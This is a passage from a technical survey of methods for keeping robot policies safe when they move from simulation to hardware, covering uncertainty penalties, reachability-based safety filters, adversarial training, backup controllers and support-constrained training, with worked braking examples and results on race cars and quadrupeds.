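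C_real(π) ≤ E_ξ[ C_ξ(π) ] + γL_C/(1 − γ) · E[ W_ξ(s, a) ]

The last average covers all the simulators and the states and actions that the policy visits in them, with later steps counting for less.

The derivation is the same as for the total variation bound, except that if a step puts the robot a distance W from where the simulator predicted, its future cost changes by at most L_C × W instead of M times the mismatch.

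If γ = 0.99, the error is 1 mm at every step and L_C is 0.02 per millimetre, the real cost exceeds the simulated cost by at most 1.98, while the total variation bound would give no useful limit.

To keep the right-hand side within the budget, As and colleagues add the error term to the cost of each step. A large enough version is

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + γL_C · max over ξ of W_ξ(s, a)

Their own formula also divides the penalty by 1 − γ. When costs are summed over a run and γ = 0.99, this makes the penalty 100 times larger than the bound requires, which is still safe but much more cautious. In practice, the engineer chooses a weight that absorbs the difference.

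This penalty resolves the three-state counterexample. If states 1 and 2 are one unit apart, L_C is 100, because the future cost is 100 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. With ε = 0.01, W is 0.01 and the penalty is 0.99 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.99 for either action. Action A now has a simulated cost of 51.48, over the budget of 50.49. Action B's simulated cost is exactly 50.49, so training selects B, which is safe in reality.

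### Disagreement as a stand-in for error

Nobody can compute that penalty before running the robot, because W compares the simulator with reality. SPiDR instead penalises how much the simulators' predictions differ from one another, which a training program can measure.

1. Draw a random simulator for the episode, as in ordinary domain randomization, and a further n simulators for comparison.
2. At each step, let the policy choose an action.
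3. Compute the next state in all n comparison simulators, starting from the same state and action.
4. Calculate the variance of the n predictions for each part of the state, and add these variances up to get v(s, a).
5. Charge the policy c(s, a) + λv(s, a) for the step, then continue the episode in its own simulator.

Here λ is the weight of the penalty, not the Lagrange multiplier. Any CMDP algorithm can then train the policy on the new cost, with the original budget. In three simulated tasks, eight comparison simulators were enough to keep the cost within budget, and using up to 32 added little to the training time.

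Suppose the comparison simulators for the braking robot have friction coefficients of 0.4 and 0.8. If the robot brakes as hard as it can, it loses 0.08 m/s in a fiftieth of a second on one floor and 0.16 m/s on the other, so the predictions differ and the policy receives a penalty. If it slows at only 2 m/s², both floors have enough grip, so the predictions agree and the penalty is zero. The penalty therefore favours braking gently, starting a metre before the obstacle.

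A stricter budget can't target behaviour in this way. As and colleagues point out that it amounts to applying the same penalty in every state, including those the simulator models accurately. On the physical race car, they tested policies trained with budgets of 7.5 and 0. Both budgets reduced the real cost, but neither brought it within the limit.

The disagreement also tends to appear where one would expect. In a simulated task where a cart balances a pole, the disagreement was greatest for large motor commands with the pole near upright, where a small push determines which way the pole falls. In another version of the task, the policy received only camera images, while the training program computed the penalty from the simulator's exact state. The policy still met the limit, so the penalty can use information that the robot will never have.

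### The theorem and its assumptions

By the theorem, any policy that solves the penalised problem satisfies C_real(π) ≤ d. This is because the penalised simulated cost is at least as large as the bound on the real cost, and training keeps the penalised cost within d.

The theorem assumes that some policy can meet the penalised budget, that the mismatch between the simulators and reality is finite in every state, and that the expected future cost changes gradually enough from one state to the next for a finite L_C to exist. The third assumption generally fails when the cost jumps at a fixed line, as it did in the Go1 trials. Rounding positions to a fine grid would make L_C finite, but very large.

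The theorem also covers only the penalty based on the true mismatch. To justify the version based on disagreement, As and colleagues prove a separate result. With high probability,

W_ξ(s, a) ≤ C₁v(s, a) + C₂ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The last two terms shrink as the number of comparison simulators grows, but C₂ε does not. Because ε limits how far reality, or any single simulator, may be from the mixture of all the simulators, part of the possible error remains however closely the simulators' predictions agree.

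The result measures ε with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is infinite if the robot can reach a next state that none of the simulators produces. The result therefore doesn't cover many of the cases where a simulator lacks some physical effect. It also requires the simulators' predictions to differ by some minimum amount in every state. As and colleagues defend this requirement by noting that real systems have noise, but noise on the real robot doesn't make the simulators' predictions differ. An engineer could add random noise to every simulator, but equal noise everywhere would add the same penalty everywhere, which again amounts to a stricter budget.

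### Trials on a race car and a Unitree Go1

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, training each method from five random seeds. They ran each policy five times on the car and ten times on the Go1.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Each step inside an obstacle incurred a cost equal to the car's kinetic energy, so fast collisions counted for more than light ones. Each step outside the arena incurred a cost of 1. As on the Go1, policies trained with domain randomization met the limit in simulation but far exceeded it on the physical car. SPiDR's policies met the limit on both robots. On the car they also earned more reward, because the other policies drove fast and overshot the goal. The Go1 result held when As and colleagues used a different learning algorithm.

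On the Go1, RAMU's policies followed the commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, while SPiDR's completed every trial without falling. This is weak evidence on whether weighting bad outcomes helps, because RAMU trained in one simulator with its default settings, without domain randomization. As and colleagues think this is the main reason it failed. They suggest combining the two methods, but didn't test the combination. In the simulated tasks where only physical settings changed, RAMU and SPiDR performed about equally well.

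The hardware results are the strongest direct evidence that a change in training can preserve a constraint on a real robot. But they come from one car and one Go1, and both constraints used quantities the researchers could measure well. Motion-capture cameras tracked the car, and As and colleagues chose joint position for the Go1 because the robot's sensors measure it accurately. The trials therefore don't test what happens when a robot misjudges its distance from a person.

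### Choosing the weight

The guarantee holds only if λ is large enough for the penalty to cover an error that nobody has measured. For the first trials on the robot, As and colleagues recommend a λ that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost of a bad step, and they relax it afterwards. On the car, they tried values of 45, 55, 60 and 65, and 45 gave a policy that was safe and performed well.

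As and colleagues argue that this is still zero-shot safety, because a high enough starting value makes the first run safe and later runs only improve performance. The argument holds if the starting value is high enough, but matching the penalty to the size of the cost doesn't establish that, since neither number depends on how the real robot behaves. They say that engineers can use their knowledge of the simulator's accuracy, which is reasonable but relies on judgement and is not part of the proof.

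Tangri and Calliess showed that the starting value can be far from a useful one. They used three simulated tasks, with a second simulator in place of the real world, to compare SPiDR with their own method, which tests each policy before deployment.

| Task | Recommended starting weight | Weight after tuning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | 7 | 0.1 |
| PointGoal, navigation among hazards | 0.66 | 0.1 |
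| IcyLake, crossing a small grid | 120 | 5 |

On IcyLake, the recommended weight was so high that no policy could meet the penalised budget. Tangri and Calliess tried four or five weights per task, ran each with three random seeds in the stand-in for reality, and kept the weight that earned the highest reward among those with the fewest unsafe deployments. With these weights, SPiDR stayed safe on all three tasks but earned less reward than their method. An engineer with a physical robot would have to find the weights by running policies on it that might be unsafe. Tangri and Calliess list SPiDR as using no real data, but note that this excludes the tuning trials.

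As and colleagues have some evidence that the weight need not be chosen so carefully. On a simulated pole-balancing task, a single weight kept the cost within budget for every range of motor strength they tried, with some loss of reward.

The three-state counterexample is an extreme case in the other direction. Its simulators are identical, so their predictions vary only by chance, with a variance of about 0.25 for either action. A weight of 3.96 gives the required penalty of 0.99, and training selects action B. With any smaller weight, the policy still picks A in some episodes and exceeds the real budget, while any larger weight leaves no policy that meets the budget in simulation. A real task would rarely be this finely balanced, but the example shows that the smallest weight that keeps the policy within the real budget can be close to the largest weight for which training has a solution.

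### When every simulator omits the same effect

Disagreement between simulators can reveal only the errors they don't share. If none of them includes the delay between the policy's command and the motor's response, they will all make the same error and agree on this point.

As and colleagues tested SPiDR on a simulated race car, with tyre forces in the test simulator but not in the training simulators. SPiDR was the only method that met the limit, and it also kept a physical car, with real tyres, within the limit. Across all six simulated tasks, the penalty was at least as large as the training simulators' underestimate of the cost, though only barely for a walking humanoid. Tangri and Calliess provide some independent support with a navigation task whose stand-in for reality had a one-step motor delay that was absent from training. SPiDR stayed safe there once they had tuned the penalty's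 weight.

The likely reason is that caution about one error often protects against another. The gentle braking policy learned to start slowing a metre before the obstacle because its simulators differed in friction. If the real robot also has a delay of 100 ms, it travels an extra 0.20 m before it begins to slow. It can make up for this by braking harder, since it can stop within 0.51 m even on the slippery floor. As and colleagues observed that SPiDR's policies drove the car more slowly, and a slower car has more room for almost any error in its motion.

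This protection is a side effect and doesn't cover every omission. If all the simulated people step aside, driving at a person will be harmless in every simulator, however widely friction, mass and motor strength vary. A penalty for uncertain braking might make the robot approach more slowly, but the robot would still come too close to someone who didn't move.

If engineers suspect an effect is missing, they can add a rough version of it and vary its strength. A random delay between 0 and 100 ms makes the simulators' predictions differ whenever the policy brakes hard, even if no simulator has the delay exactly right. Simulated people who sometimes stand still would likewise make the predictions differ when the robot approaches someone, provided the comparison simulators include both people who stand still and people who don't.

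## Safety filters and backup controllers

A safety filter checks a policy's actions while the robot runs and leaves the policy unchanged. Engineers can therefore use the same filter with several policies, including ones trained without safety constraints. Training in varied simulators and adding uncertainty penalties make the policy itself more cautious, so engineers have to apply these methods again for every new policy.

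The check repeats at every time step:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter scores how safe the robot would be after taking it.
3. If the score is high enough, the robot executes the action. If not, it executes a safer one, which may come from a backup controller or may be the nearest action that passes the check.

Most of the difficulty is in choosing a good score. Distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor one because a fast robot two metres from a wall may already be unable to stop.

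### The safety value function

Reachability analysis, a branch of control theory, starts from a margin h(s) that is negative when the robot has failed. For a robot that must stay half a metre from a wall, h(s) can be the distance to the wall minus 0.5 m. The safety value function V(s) is the smallest margin the robot will ever have from state s onwards if it acts as safely as it can. If action a takes the robot from s to f(s, a), then V satisfies the equation that Li used for the humanoid's filters:

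V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s, a)) }

The smallest margin is either the present one or the smallest one still to come after the best available action.

Suppose a robot drives straight at a wall at 0, 1 or 2 m/s. It travels at a constant speed during each half-second step, then can change speed by at most 1 m/s. When braking from 2 m/s, it travels 1 m in the first step and 0.5 m in the second, so it needs 1.5 m to stop. A stationary robot can stay where it is, so its V equals h. Working backwards from there gives the other values, all in metres.

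| Distance and speed | h now | V after braking | V after holding speed | V |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 m, 0 m/s | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 m, 1 m/s | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 m, 2 m/s | 2.0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1.5 m, 2 m/s | 1.0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 |

In the last row the robot is still 1 m from its limit, but nothing it does can prevent a violation. Holding 2 m/s at a distance of 2.5 m would put the robot in that state, so if the policy proposes this, the filter brakes instead. At 3.5 m the filter would still let the robot hold its speed.

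V depends on the worst moment in a trajectory, whereas the cost in a CMDP is a sum over time, so safe behavior during the rest of the trajectory can't offset one close approach in V.

Engineers can compute V exactly on a grid when the robot has few state variables. *Gameplay Filters* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) puts the practical limit at five or six, whereas a walking robot needs 30 to 50. With 100 grid values per variable, six variables give a trillion states.

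### Control barrier functions

The filter in the example does nothing until the last safe moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function lets it intervene earlier and more gently. This is a function B(s) that is negative in every failure state and for which, whenever B(s) is at least zero, the robot has some action satisfying

B(f(s, a)) ≥ κB(s)

Here κ is a number between 0 and 1, and a single step may use up at most a fraction 1 − κ of the remaining margin. If B starts at or above zero, it never becomes negative, so the robot never fails. Among the actions that satisfy the inequality, the filter picks the one closest to the policy's proposal.

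The safety value function can serve as B. By the equation for V, the safest action never lowers V, so some action always satisfies the inequality. At 3.5 m and 2 m/s, V is 1.5. With κ = 0.5, the next V must be at least 0.75, but holding speed would lower it to 0.5, so this filter brakes one step earlier than the one above. With κ = 0.25, it would let the robot hold its speed.

For a simple vehicle, an engineer can write B by hand, for example as the distance to the wall minus both the braking distance and the half-metre limit. There is no general method for doing this for a legged robot, so *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) learns safety value functions in simulation and uses them as barrier functions.

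### Learning the filter

The network that estimates V is called a critic. For each simulated step from s to s′, training moves the critic's estimate for s towards

(1 − γ)h(s) + γ min{ h(s), V(s′) }

where V(s′) is a recent estimate for the next state. The discount factor γ helps the repeated updates settle. A second network learns the actions that raise the critic's estimate and becomes the backup controller. The training program needs no equations of motion, only a simulator that returns the next state.

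In *One Filter to Deploy Them All*, Lin, Peng and Bansal (2024) represented a four-legged robot by only its position and heading, which made V computable on a grid of 600,000 points. They computed V for 1,000 random layouts of circular obstacles and trained a network to reproduce the results from a lidar scan.

Lin and colleagues also measured the network's errors on layouts it had not trained on. It overestimated V by more than 0.49 m in at most 1% of the sampled cases, so their filter intervenes when the estimate falls to 0.49 m rather than to zero. Covering all but 0.1% of cases would require a threshold of 0.99 m, which would close off many narrow passages. They warn that this guarantee may not hold in the real world, where scenes may differ from the simulated layouts.

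### Why a filter can fail on hardware

V depends on f, which in these systems comes from a simulator or a simplified model. Suppose the real floor is slippery, so the robot approaching the wall can lose only 0.5 m/s per step and now needs 2.5 m to stop from 2 m/s. The filter's checks, which are correct for the simulated robot, still allow the real one to hold its speed at 3.5 m. The filter starts braking at 2.5 m, and the robot comes to rest against the wall.

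Lin and colleagues produced this kind of failure on a Unitree Go1. The robot had to walk through a maze of walls and obstacles, and in half of the tests an oil-soaked tarpaulin lay just before the first obstacle. One system they tested was Agile But Safe (ABS), an earlier design with a fast policy, a learned value function and a recovery policy. ABS collided in 1 of 10 runs on the normal floor and in 8 of 10 with the oil. The same fast policy with no filter collided in 9 of 10 runs with the oil. Lin and colleagues report that ABS intervened too late.

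The value function in ABS is also specific to one policy. If engineers fine-tune that policy, they have to retrain the value function too, or it will score actions for a robot that no longer moves the same way.

Perception errors can also make a filter fail. If it classifies a glass door as an opening, it computes a high V for the space in front of the door, even if its model of the robot is accurate. Li's camera filter, which did badly on hardware, may also have had a perception problem. Lin and colleagues trained their network on layouts with scattered obstacles but no walls, and they believe this made real corridors unfamiliar to it. To get the Go1 through cluttered indoor spaces, they discarded all lidar readings outside a 90-degree cone in front of the robot and switched off the 0.49 m correction. The robot navigated the corridors, but with less protection than in the maze.

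### Training against an adversary

One way to allow for errors in f is to add a disturbance w, such as a push, and assume the worst:

V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) }

*ISAACS* (2022) introduced a training scheme in which two networks play a game. The adversary learns to make the robot fail by choosing disturbances within a fixed bound, and the backup controller learns to prevent failure. A controller that could beat the strongest possible adversary would withstand every disturbance within the bound, but the trained networks only approximate that result.

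In the wall example, suppose the adversary may halve the braking. The filter then starts braking at 3.5 m instead of 2.5 m, and on the slippery floor the robot stops 1 m from the wall. On a floor with good grip it starts braking earlier than it needs to.

A bound on pushes can also cover simulator errors that have the same effect as a push within the bound. For a 15 kg wheeled robot, a drop in the friction coefficient from 0.8 to 0.4 reduces the maximum braking force by 0.4 × 15 × 9.81, or about 59 N. An adversary limited to 30 N can imitate a drop to about 0.6, and one limited to 60 N can imitate the whole drop. The bound does not cover a sensor that misses an obstacle, because no push on the body has the same effect.

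Nguyen and colleagues trained an adversary that could push a robot's torso with up to 50 N. Their filter simulates a short match instead of relying on the critic's score. In the match, the robot takes the proposed action and then hands control to the backup controller while the adversary attacks. If the simulated robot reaches a stable stance without falling, the filter allows the action. A match can take several time steps to compute, so the result applies to a later group of steps.

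They tested this filter on a Ghost Robotics S40, a four-legged robot, by tugging it with a rope as it walked and by sending it over irregular terrain, which had not been part of training.

| Filter | Tugging, runs without a fall | Individual tugs withstood | Irregular terrain, runs without a fall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 of 10 | 6 of 16 | 5 of 10 |
| Critic's score | 4 of 10 | 22 of 28 | 5 of 10 |
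| Simulated match | 7 of 10 | 53 of 56 | 10 of 10 |

With the simulated match, the weakest tug that toppled the robot peaked at 52.7 N, just above the training bound. On the terrain, a difference as large as 10 to 5 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. The safety filter slowed the robot, which took 41 seconds on average to reach the goal, compared with 16 seconds for the unfiltered robot when it didn't fall.

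A Unitree Go2 with its own version of the filter stayed up in 8 of 10 tugging runs, including all five in which the tugs stayed within the 50 N bound. It fell only at peaks above 104 N and once withstood 215 N. However, the manufacturer's walking controller stayed up in 7 of 10 runs, including all five within the bound, so these tests don't show that the filter was better. Nguyen and colleagues caution that they could not repeat tugs exactly, so all of these comparisons are rough.

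They also compared adversarial training with domain randomization. The backup policy trained against an adversary withstood at least 100 N from each of four directions on the S40, while a policy trained with randomized disturbances withstood only 43 N from its weakest direction. They attribute the difference to random disturbances rarely being the worst ones. If toppling a robot takes ten well-aimed pushes in a row and a random push is well aimed one time in ten, that sequence will occur once in ten billion attempts.

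Later work has improved the training. *MAGICS* (2024) changes how the competing networks update, and its filter kept a Go2 upright through a 25-second test in which a person pulled it with a peak force above 120 N. This is a single demonstration, and hand-applied forces are hard to compare between papers.

### Estimating the disturbance while the robot runs

If a safety filter's error bound is large enough for an oily floor, the filter will restrict the robot more than necessary on a dry one. The 2024 survey *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* notes that filters built to tolerate errors can be far more conservative than the policy was in training, which hurts performance. It also found few attempts to certify that a learned policy is safe at deployment while accounting for the sim-to-real gap.

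Lin and colleagues made the bound an input to their network. As the robot walks, their program compares the robot's position with the one the simple model predicted from two seconds earlier. It collects two seconds of these errors, drops the most extreme fifth, and sets the bound at the average plus two standard deviations. When the robot starts to slip, the errors grow, V falls, and the filter intervenes earlier.

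This filter was run in the maze with five combinations of planner and walking controller, two of which had no obstacle avoidance. The table gives the collision totals.

| | Normal floor | Oily patch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 31 of 50 runs | 48 of 50 runs |
| Filter with estimated disturbance | 1 of 50 runs | 9 of 50 runs |

On the oil, the fast policy from ABS collided in 1 of 10 runs with the new filter and 8 of 10 with ABS's own filter. Luck alone would produce a gap that large about 0.5% of the time. The disturbance estimate also seems essential. In simulation, a planner that ignored obstacles collided in 80% of runs with no filter and 79% with the new filter when it lacked the estimate.

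Nine collisions in 50 are still a lot for a safety system, and the true rate could be between about 9% and 31%. Lin and colleagues give two likely causes besides errors in the network: the real disturbance can exceed the estimate, and the estimate rises only after the robot has begun to slip. A robot that walks onto oil at 2 m/s may reach the obstacle before the estimate has risen enough.

The simple model also does not represent falling over. The filter sends speed and turning commands and relies on the walking controller to carry them out and keep the robot upright.

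### An intermediate stage between simulator and robot

A policy trained in a crude simulator may learn from scenes that look little like real rooms. *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2022) adds a training stage called Lab, which is more realistic than the first simulator and in which safety already matters. The robot learns two policies for indoor navigation, one that heads for the goal and a backup that avoids collisions. A safety filter switches to the backup policy when a critic, learned in the first simulator by the reachability method, judges that the robot is near danger. In Lab, the filter also blocks unsafe actions while the policies keep learning.

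The critic learns from the size of the safety margin, so it also learns from near misses. Hsu and colleagues compared it with two earlier critics that learned only from whether a failure had occurred. The margin-based critic marked a wider band of states around obstacles as unsafe, and with it the robot had far fewer violations in the Lab stage and in real deployment.

The Lab stage also yields a guarantee about new rooms, based on a statistical result called a PAC-Bayes bound. Training produces a probability distribution P over policies, and the robot draws one policy from it for each run. If R̂ is the failure rate in N training environments and R is the expected rate in new ones, a common form of the bound is

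R ≤ R̂ + √( (KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ)) / (2N) )

KL(P‖P₀) measures how far training has moved the distribution from a starting distribution P₀, which is fixed before training. Moving far from P₀ to fit the training environments weakens the guarantee. The bound fails with probability at most δ. For example, with 1,000 training environments, a KL term of 10, δ = 0.01 and a failure rate of 10% in training, the bound on the failure rate in new environments is about 20%.

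Hsu and colleagues obtained guaranteed success and safety rates of 70–90%. The guarantee assumes that new rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms, so it covers unfamiliar furniture but not a real camera or floor unlike any in the Lab environments.

The hardware test consisted of three runs in each of 10 real indoor spaces, with only colour images as input. Thirty runs can reveal a gross failure but are too few to confirm that the guarantee holds, since a policy with a true success rate of 80% would often score anywhere between 66% and 94%.

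### When avoiding failure blocks the task

A filter that only avoids failure may block actions that are risky but necessary. In a study of this problem by Oh and colleagues, a Go2 must jump a 25 cm gap. Its policy only walks towards the far side, and the filter has to turn the walk into a run-up, a crouch, a jump and a safe landing.

The filter by Oh and colleagues uses two value functions. The one used after the jump measures how well the robot can stay safe indefinitely on the far side. The one used before the jump measures how well the robot can reach a state from which it can stay safe, without failing on the way. The margins cover the body's height above the ground, its tilt, and contact by anything other than the feet. The team trained both functions against an adversary that could push any part of the torso with up to 30 N, then ran 1,000 simulated attempts with each filter.

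| What the filter preserves | Stayed safe | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoiding failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Avoiding failure and reaching the far side | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reaching the far side and staying safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The filter that only avoided failure was about as safe as the new one, but it almost never let the robot complete the jump. The new filter still failed in 13% of attempts under simulated attack. Its mathematical guarantee applies to exact value functions, but Oh and colleagues note that it doesn't automatically extend to learned ones.

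On hardware, a Go2 with this filter crossed the gap, landed and stayed upright. Oh and colleagues show the run in photographs but don't report how many attempts were made, so the run shows that transfer is possible, but its success rate is unknown.

*Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) trains the policy together with a safety filter, so the policy can learn to compete within the filter's limits. In its hardware test, a Go2 tried to get past a human defender to a target line, and in other trials defended it against the human. Two comparison policies stayed safe in only 30–60% of attacking trials. A policy trained with constrained policy optimisation, a standard CMDP algorithm, violated safety in every attacking trial. It had no violations when defending, but only because it moved passively and never challenged the human at close range.

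### Retraining only the perception

*SafeLoop*, the system for robot arms described earlier, combines a risk predictor retrained on real images with a decision network taken unchanged from simulation. The predictor uses camera images, joint readings and the proposed action to estimate the probability of a hazard to the arm, such as a collision, and the time until it occurs. It estimates the same two quantities for hazards to objects, such as a drop. The decision network takes these four estimates and recent joint positions as input. About once a second, it chooses whether to continue, save the current position as a safe one, or return to a saved position.

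The three physical tasks behind its 78% average reduction in hazards were folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer.

Backing the arm away from a predicted hazard seems to matter as much as predicting the hazard. In simulation, hazards to the arm occurred in 20.8% of runs with one arm-control model. Sampling a new action without moving the arm lowered this only to 16.6%, probably because an arm that is already wedged stays wedged. The full system, which also backs the arm up, lowered it to 5.2%. When the arm simply stopped at each predicted hazard, it completed almost no tasks.

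The approach depends on spotting hazards early. A cup takes about 0.4 seconds to fall 0.8 m, which is less than the interval between decisions. Backing up can't undo a spill, and if the control model always responds to a scene in the same way, the arm may return to the same hazard. Positions are saved because the predictor rated them as low risk, so a wrong rating can send the arm back to an unsafe place.

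### A simpler controller in reserve

In all of these systems, at least part of the filter is a neural network that nobody can fully verify. The Simplex design, which control engineers have used for decades, pairs a capable but untrusted controller, here the learned policy, with a simpler backup controller that engineers can analyse mathematically. A rule switches control to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe.

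A train example from Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, shows such a rule. The train is at position x with speed v and must stop before point e. It can accelerate at A or brake at B, and the controller acts at least every T seconds. A learned controller may accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

The safety filter calculates where the train would stop if it accelerated for one full control period and then braked. If that point is past the limit e, the train brakes. Engineers can prove that the train never passes e, whatever the learned controller proposes.

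The proof applies to a model of the train, which may also be wrong. At 20 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 s, the rule lets the train accelerate if at least 230.4 m of track remain. If wet rails reduce the actual braking deceleration to 0.8 m/s², a train that accelerates at exactly that distance passes the stopping point at about 9 m/s and overruns it by about 53 m. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that such rules require an accurate model of everything relevant to safety, and that a deliberately pessimistic model can make the system overcautious.

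One approach leaves some quantities in the model unknown and proves safety for any values within stated bounds. As the train runs, it measures its actual acceleration, and a statistical procedure uses the measurements to tighten the bounds, with a known limit on the probability that they are wrong. Suppose the initial bounds guarantee braking at only 0.6 m/s². The train then needs about 370 m of track ahead before it may accelerate. If measurements raise the guaranteed figure to 0.75 m/s², it needs about 300 m.

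A backup controller that is both simple and safe is also hard to find for many robots. A wheeled robot can usually brake, but a walking robot can't safely freeze mid-stride, and a drone can't safely switch off its rotors. Nguyen and colleagues partly solve this by having the learned backup controller bring the robot to a stable stance, which a fixed-pose controller then holds. In their simulations, this filter prevented every fall, however short the simulated match was. With short matches, a version that checked only whether the robot had fallen yet did worse than no filter, since a robot still upright may already be toppling.

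Even an adaptive rule covers only the unknowns engineers have written into it. Feng and colleagues' simplest version assumes that the train's real acceleration is a fixed multiple of the commanded acceleration plus a constant. If the brakes fade as they heat up, that assumption fails, and bounds estimated from gentle stops on cold brakes may be wrong in an emergency. *Real-DRL* (2025) describes such hidden gaps between model and reality as a continuing obstacle to assuring the safety of physical systems.

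## Adapting to the real robot with real data

Data from the physical robot can correct both the simulator and the policy, whereas a safety filter can only block dangerous actions. But the most informative data come from close to a safety limit, so collecting them can cause a violation.

Recordings of gentle braking contain little information about how slippery a floor is. To tell a friction coefficient of 0.4 from one of 0.8, the robot has to try to brake harder than 3.9 m/s². An engineer can arrange this in an empty room, but it is harder to find out safely how far a humanoid can lean before it falls.

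### Correcting the simulator

The most cautious approach does not let the robot experiment. Engineers record it while it runs a controller they already trust, or while a person steers it, as Li did to fine-tune the humanoid's filters. They then adjust simulator settings such as friction, mass and delay to minimize the replay error, a process called system identification.

Josifovski, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, compared the joint torques of a simulated and a physical KUKA arm and settled on a stiffness coefficient of 10 and a damping coefficient of 20. Their policy had trained with both coefficients varying between 10 and 1,000, so the fitted values were at or near the bottom of the training range. If training drew values evenly, only about 1% of the draws for either coefficient fell between 10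 and 20, so the policy had little practice with anything like the real robot even though the range included it.

Engineers can also rebuild the robot's surroundings in simulation. In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) scanned objects with a phone app, edited some of the shapes by hand and arranged them to match the real scene. A scan records an object's shape but not its weight or friction, so they still varied those during training.

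World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) describes a commercial system that reconstructs the robot, its sensors and the objects around it from recordings of a task. In one check, a simulated and a physical two-armed robot packed a box using the same sequence of commands, with no feedback to correct errors, and the objects' movements closely matched. The company says policies trained entirely in its simulations work on physical robots, and the simulations predict which policies will fail. These are the company's claims about its own product, and they concern task success.

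All of this relies on the robot being safe while engineers record it. Even a close fit doesn't guarantee that a new policy will be safe, especially if it moves the robot faster than in the recordings.

### Staying within demonstrated behaviour

Training can exploit whatever errors remain in a corrected simulator. Yu and colleagues try to prevent this by restricting simulation training to actions that a policy learned from real demonstrations could already produce. Their method, SCORE, has four steps:

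1. A person remotely operates a robot arm and hand through a task 90 to 170 times.
2. A network learns to imitate the person. It takes an observation o and random noise z and produces an action π_base(o, z). Different noise gives different plausible actions, such as gripping a bottle by the neck or the body.
3. Engineers freeze this network. In simulation, a second network learns to choose the noise that makes the task succeed.
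4. Both networks run together on the physical robot, with no further training.

This is support-constrained reinforcement learning, where the support is the set of actions the frozen network can produce for a given observation. The second network can make a rare action common, but it can't introduce an action outside the set. The full version of SCORE relaxes this constraint slightly by adding a small correction to each action.

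The team compared SCORE with other ways of improving the same imitation policy in simulation. The table shows average success over eight tasks, with 8 to 24 real trials per task.

| Training in simulation | Success in simulation | Success on the robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (imitation policy) | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Penalty for departing from demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
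| Small corrections only | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Choosing the noise only | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| Choosing the noise, with small corrections | 76.2% | 89.9% |

Unconstrained training also produced dangerous behaviour. In a task of pushing a ball into a goal, the policy exploited the simulator's contact model by striking the table hard with the hand and trapping the ball. It succeeded in 91.1% of simulated attempts but only 20% of real ones. With the penalty for departing from demonstrations, the fingers dragged along the table and one was damaged.

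SCORE's theory depends on simulation ranking policies correctly:

J_sim(π) ≥ J_sim(π′) implies J_real(π) ≥ J_real(π′)

This only has to hold for realisable policies, meaning those that never rely on a state or action that is impossible on the real robot. The simulator doesn't need to predict success rates accurately, and it didn't for the imitation policy, which did far better on the robot than in simulation, where the team had deliberately made the conditions harder.

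The results fit the assumption for policies that stay close to the demonstrations. The imitation policy, the small corrections and the two versions of SCORE rank in the same order in both columns. The small corrections scored higher than the imitation policy in every task in simulation, but on the robot the imitation policy was ahead in three tasks. Its lead was only one trial in each, which could easily be luck.

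In simulation, unconstrained training also ranked far above the imitation policy, and on the robot the order was reversed. This doesn't contradict the assumption, because the unconstrained policies relied on contacts that don't exist in reality. But the assumption is hard to use on its own, because an engineer who has only simulation results can't tell which policies are realisable.

Using SCORE for safety would require a different assumption, that simulation ranks policies correctly by cost. Yu and colleagues measured task success and speed, so they didn't test this assumption. Other evidence is mixed. In Peng and colleagues' trials, pretrained arm policies kept their safety ranking on the real arm, but simulated and real violation rates barely correlated across conditions.

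The demonstrated behaviour must also be safe. Some demonstrations included deliberate misses and drops, because these taught the robot to recover. For picking up a cube, adding such attempts left the imitation policy's success rate unchanged but raised SCORE's from 40% to 100%. Dropping a cube is harmless, but collecting equivalent data with a humanoid would require dangerous falls. If the imitation policy can produce an unsafe action, SCORE can choose it, and may do so more often if the action speeds up the task. SCORE finished tasks 36.8% faster on average, which is an advantage only if the robot stays within its speed and force limits.

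### Estimating the robot's dynamics as it runs

A robot can also adjust its behaviour during operation without further training. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* uses a network called an encoder to summarise recent experience as a short list of numbers, z, that describes how the robot and its surroundings behave. The encoder combines estimates of z from each recorded step, each with its own uncertainty, so the overall estimate becomes more precise as the robot gathers data. The policy takes z as an input, so it can act differently on a slippery floor than on a dry one.

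Early estimates of z are poor, so the robot starts cautiously. A second network predicts the distribution of future cost, and a setting η between 0 and 1 determines how much of that distribution the program averages. It averages all outcomes when η = 0 and only the worst tenth when η = 0.9, a measure called CVaR. If the average is over the budget, the program changes the proposed action to lower it. As the estimate of z improves, η falls and the robot becomes less cautious.

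The safety condition is

Δ(η) ≥ L · ε(N)

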